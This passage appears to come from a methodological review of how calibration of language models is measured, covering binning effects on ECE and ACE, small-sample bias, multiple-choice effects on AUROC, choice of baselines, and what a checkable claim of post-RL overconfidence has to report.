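ECE also depends on how the researcher groups answers into bins. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) points out that overconfident and underconfident predictions can cancel within one bin. Suppose a model gives 50 answers a confidence of 0.91 and gets all of them right, and gives another 50 a confidence of 0.99 and gets 45 right. Its average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95. With ten bins of equal width, all 100 answers fall in the top bin and ECE is 0. With narrower bins that separate the two groups, ECE is 0.09. The AUROC is 0.24, much worse than chance, because all five errors have the higher confidence.

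Kumar and colleagues prove that grouping predictions into bins can never raise the measured calibration error above the true error, but it can hide most of it. For any choice of bins, one can construct a case in which the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49. The gap was smaller in practice. For an image classifier that they had already recalibrated, they measured an error of about 0.02 on ImageNet with 15 bins, then found with finer bins that the true error was at least twice that.

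A few bins are especially likely to dominate ECE for language models after reinforcement learning, because their confidence is so concentrated. Nixon and colleagues observe that even in ordinary classifiers one or two bins usually contribute most of ECE. Stated confidence has a similar problem. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) finds that models asked for a number from 0 to 100 mostly use a few round ones, which leaves many bins sparse or empty and makes the ECE estimate unreliable.

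A common remedy is to choose bins that each contain the same number of answers, a variant that Nixon and colleagues call adaptive calibration error (ACE). They found that ACE ranked methods more consistently than equal-width bins did when the number of bins changed. But variants of calibration error still disagree about which model is better. When Nixon and colleagues ranked ten classifiers of the same design by many variants, the average rank correlation between variants (1 means identical order) was 0.43 to 0.62 on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, and 0.11 to 0.35 on handwritten digits.

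Zeng and colleagues report both ECE and ACE, which differ by up to 0.021. This difference is negligible next to the fall from 0.752 to 0.240 during distillation, but it is larger than some of the changes they attribute to reinforcement learning. On GPQA, the 14B model's ECE fell from 0.244 to 0.225, and its ACE from 0.243 to 0.233, about half as much.

Yaldiz and colleagues used bins with equal numbers of answers and also checked two metrics that score the probabilities of all the options instead of only the chosen one. They report that the relative trends across methods were preserved, which is nearly right. SFT had lower error than GRPO in all twelve comparisons on ECE and in ten of the twelve on the extra metrics. The two exceptions are both for the 8B model on OpenBookQA, where GRPO had lower error (2.02 against 2.06 and 4.63 against 5.06). These differences are too small to affect their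 main conclusion.

### Small test sets

Although binning hides some calibration errors, a small test set can make ECE too high. If a perfectly calibrated model answers GPQA's 198 questions, the share of right answers in each bin will still differ a little from the average confidence by chance. ECE adds up the absolute values of these differences, so they don't cancel. The model's expected ECE is roughly 0.03 if all its answers fall into one bin around 70% confidence and 0.07 if they spread evenly over ten bins. DeepSeek-R1's ECE on GPQA in Zeng and colleagues' table is 0.082, so a good part of it could be noise.

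This bias is larger for a model that varies its confidence than for one that always gives the same value. In Yaldiz and colleagues' comparison, it therefore raises the ECE of SFT, which spread confidence widely, more than that of GRPO, which didn't. SFT still had the lower ECE, so the bias can't explain their result.

Kumar and colleagues recommend a correction from weather forecasting that subtracts an estimate of the bias. They prove that the number of answers it needs grows with the square root of the number of bins, while the number needed for the usual estimate grows in proportion to the number of bins. None of the before-and-after tables above uses this correction.

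The AIME figures come from 60 problems, each run five times. Repeating the runs reduces the noise from sampling answers, but if the 60 problems happen to suit one of the models, that model will have an advantage in all five runs.

### AUROC on multiple-choice questions

AUROC doesn't depend on bins or on the level of confidence, but the question format can raise it. Yoon and colleagues found three cases in which an instruction-tuned model had a higher AUROC than its reasoning counterpart, all on multiple-choice sets. On the mathematical part of SuperGPQA, GLM-4 had an AUROC of 0.681 and GLM-Z1 0.633, although GLM-4 was worse on ECE (0.208 against 0.112) and Brier score (0.256 against 0.216).

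The cause was visible in the instruction-tuned models' answers. They tended to state 95% confidence when the answer they worked out was among the options, and 85% when it wasn't and they chose the closest option instead. The models could tell from the options whether their calculation had gone wrong.

An invented example shows how much answer options can affect AUROC. A model answers 100 multiple-choice questions. On 60 of them, the answer it works out is among the options, and it gets 54 right. On the other 40, it picks the nearest option and gets 8 right. If it states 95% confidence on the first group and 85% on the second, its AUROC is 0.86, which looks excellent, but its ECE is 0.29. Without the options, the model would have no reason to state anything but 95% on every question, so its AUROC would be 0.5.

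Yoon and colleagues call this an unearned advantage and attribute part of it to the use of only two confidence values. The clue from the options is a convincing explanation, but having two values shouldn't help by itself. Merging confidence levels can raise AUROC only if, somewhere among those levels, answers with higher confidence are right less often. "Inflated" is also a debatable word, since the 85% answers really were less likely to be right. The objection is that the figure doesn't carry over to open questions, which is how most people use these models. On TriviaQA, which has no options, GLM-Z1 had the higher AUROC by a wide margin.

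The decoding method can also change the comparison. With greedy decoding, R1-Distill-Qwen's AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.782, against 0.769 for Qwen2.5-Instruct. When Yoon and colleagues sampled R1-Distill-Qwen's answers at its recommended temperature, its average AUROC was 0.767, which removed the advantage. Its ECE was still much lower than Qwen2.5-Instruct's (0.070 against 0.129).

### Compared with what?

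"Reinforcement learning made the model overconfident" is a claim about a change, so it needs a baseline, and studies use very different ones.

The most direct baseline is the same model just before the training. But even that model may already be overconfident, as the Qwen3 models in Yaldiz and colleagues' experiment were, and then the comparison can't show what the training would do to a well-calibrated model.

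Many studies instead compare models with different training histories, usually a reasoning model and an instruction-tuned one. In Yoon and colleagues' tests on TriviaQA, Skywork's OR1-Preview had a much lower ECE than Qwen2.5-Instruct but a slightly higher one than R1-Distill-Qwen, the model Skywork started from. Only the comparison with R1-Distill-Qwen isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, because the one with Qwen2.5-Instruct also includes the effects of distillation and the long reasoning traces that came with it.

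The order is reversed on the factual questions in Zeng and colleagues' study. On the questions that all three 32B models attempted, the model trained with reinforcement learning had a lower ECE than the distilled model but a slightly higher ECE than the instruction-tuned model.

Comparing one model's answers with and without a reasoning trace measures the effect of the trace, not of training. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, changing the prompt so that Gemma3-4B produced a trace on OK-VQA questions made it look worse calibrated on two measures and better on a third. The ECE of its answer probability rose from 0.349 to 0.410, and that of its probability of "yes" rose from 0.416 to 0.557, while the ECE of agreement among samples fell from 0.450 to 0.352.

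Papers that propose a calibration reward often take a GRPO-trained model as the baseline. Ma and colleagues, for example, report that two earlier methods substantially reduced ECE and PCE on AIME24 relative to GRPO. By their token-based measure, PCE on AIME24 was 0.431 before training and 0.505 after GRPO, so a method that reached 0.47 would improve on GRPO but still leave the model more overconfident than it was before training.

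When a claim's only baseline is perfect calibration, the verdict depends almost entirely on the choice of questions. Measure A in the example above has an ECE of 0 on the 100 questions, but a tester would find it overconfident by 30 points on the 50 hard ones alone and underconfident by 30 on the easy ones alone. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that real models' overconfidence also differed from one question set to another. In one test, the researchers made the task harder by narrowing the margin within which an answer counted as right. Overconfidence grew because stated confidence didn't fall as fast as accuracy.

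### What a checkable claim has to name

Another researcher can check a claim of overconfidence only if it comes with enough detail to repeat the calculation. The cases above suggest what that includes:

- The measure of confidence, and the point at which the researcher read it. On MMLU-Pro, where the models in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) got only 16% to 29% of the questions right, average stated confidence was 25 to 60 points above average token probability for the same answers.
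- The prompt. Zeng and colleagues' 14B model had a lower ECE on AIME after reinforcement learning when it stated its confidence along with the answer, but a higher one (0.244 against 0.223) when they asked in a second turn.
- The questions, including how many there were, whether they had options and whether the model could decline to answer.
- The baseline, with its training history.
- Accuracy and average confidence before and after, and not only the error between them.
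- A metric for discrimination, such as AUROC, alongside ECE, and the number and type of bins.

Average confidence minus accuracy is the simplest number to report alongside ECE. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* defines overconfidence as this difference, a definition borrowed from psychology, because ECE doesn't show the direction of the error. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* also recommends reporting signed gaps next to ECE, along with the share of replies from which a program could extract a confidence figure. That study left out any prompt version for which the share was below 80%, since the remaining replies may not be typical.

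On CommonsenseQA, the probability Qwen3-1.7B gave to its answer letter after a reasoning trace exceeded its accuracy by about 30 points before GRPO and about 24 points afterwards. On 60 AIME problems, the distilled 14B model's stated confidence exceeded its accuracy by up to 34 points before reinforcement learning on programming problems and up to 22 points afterwards. In both cases the gap narrowed by about as much as accuracy rose, and the model remained overconfident.
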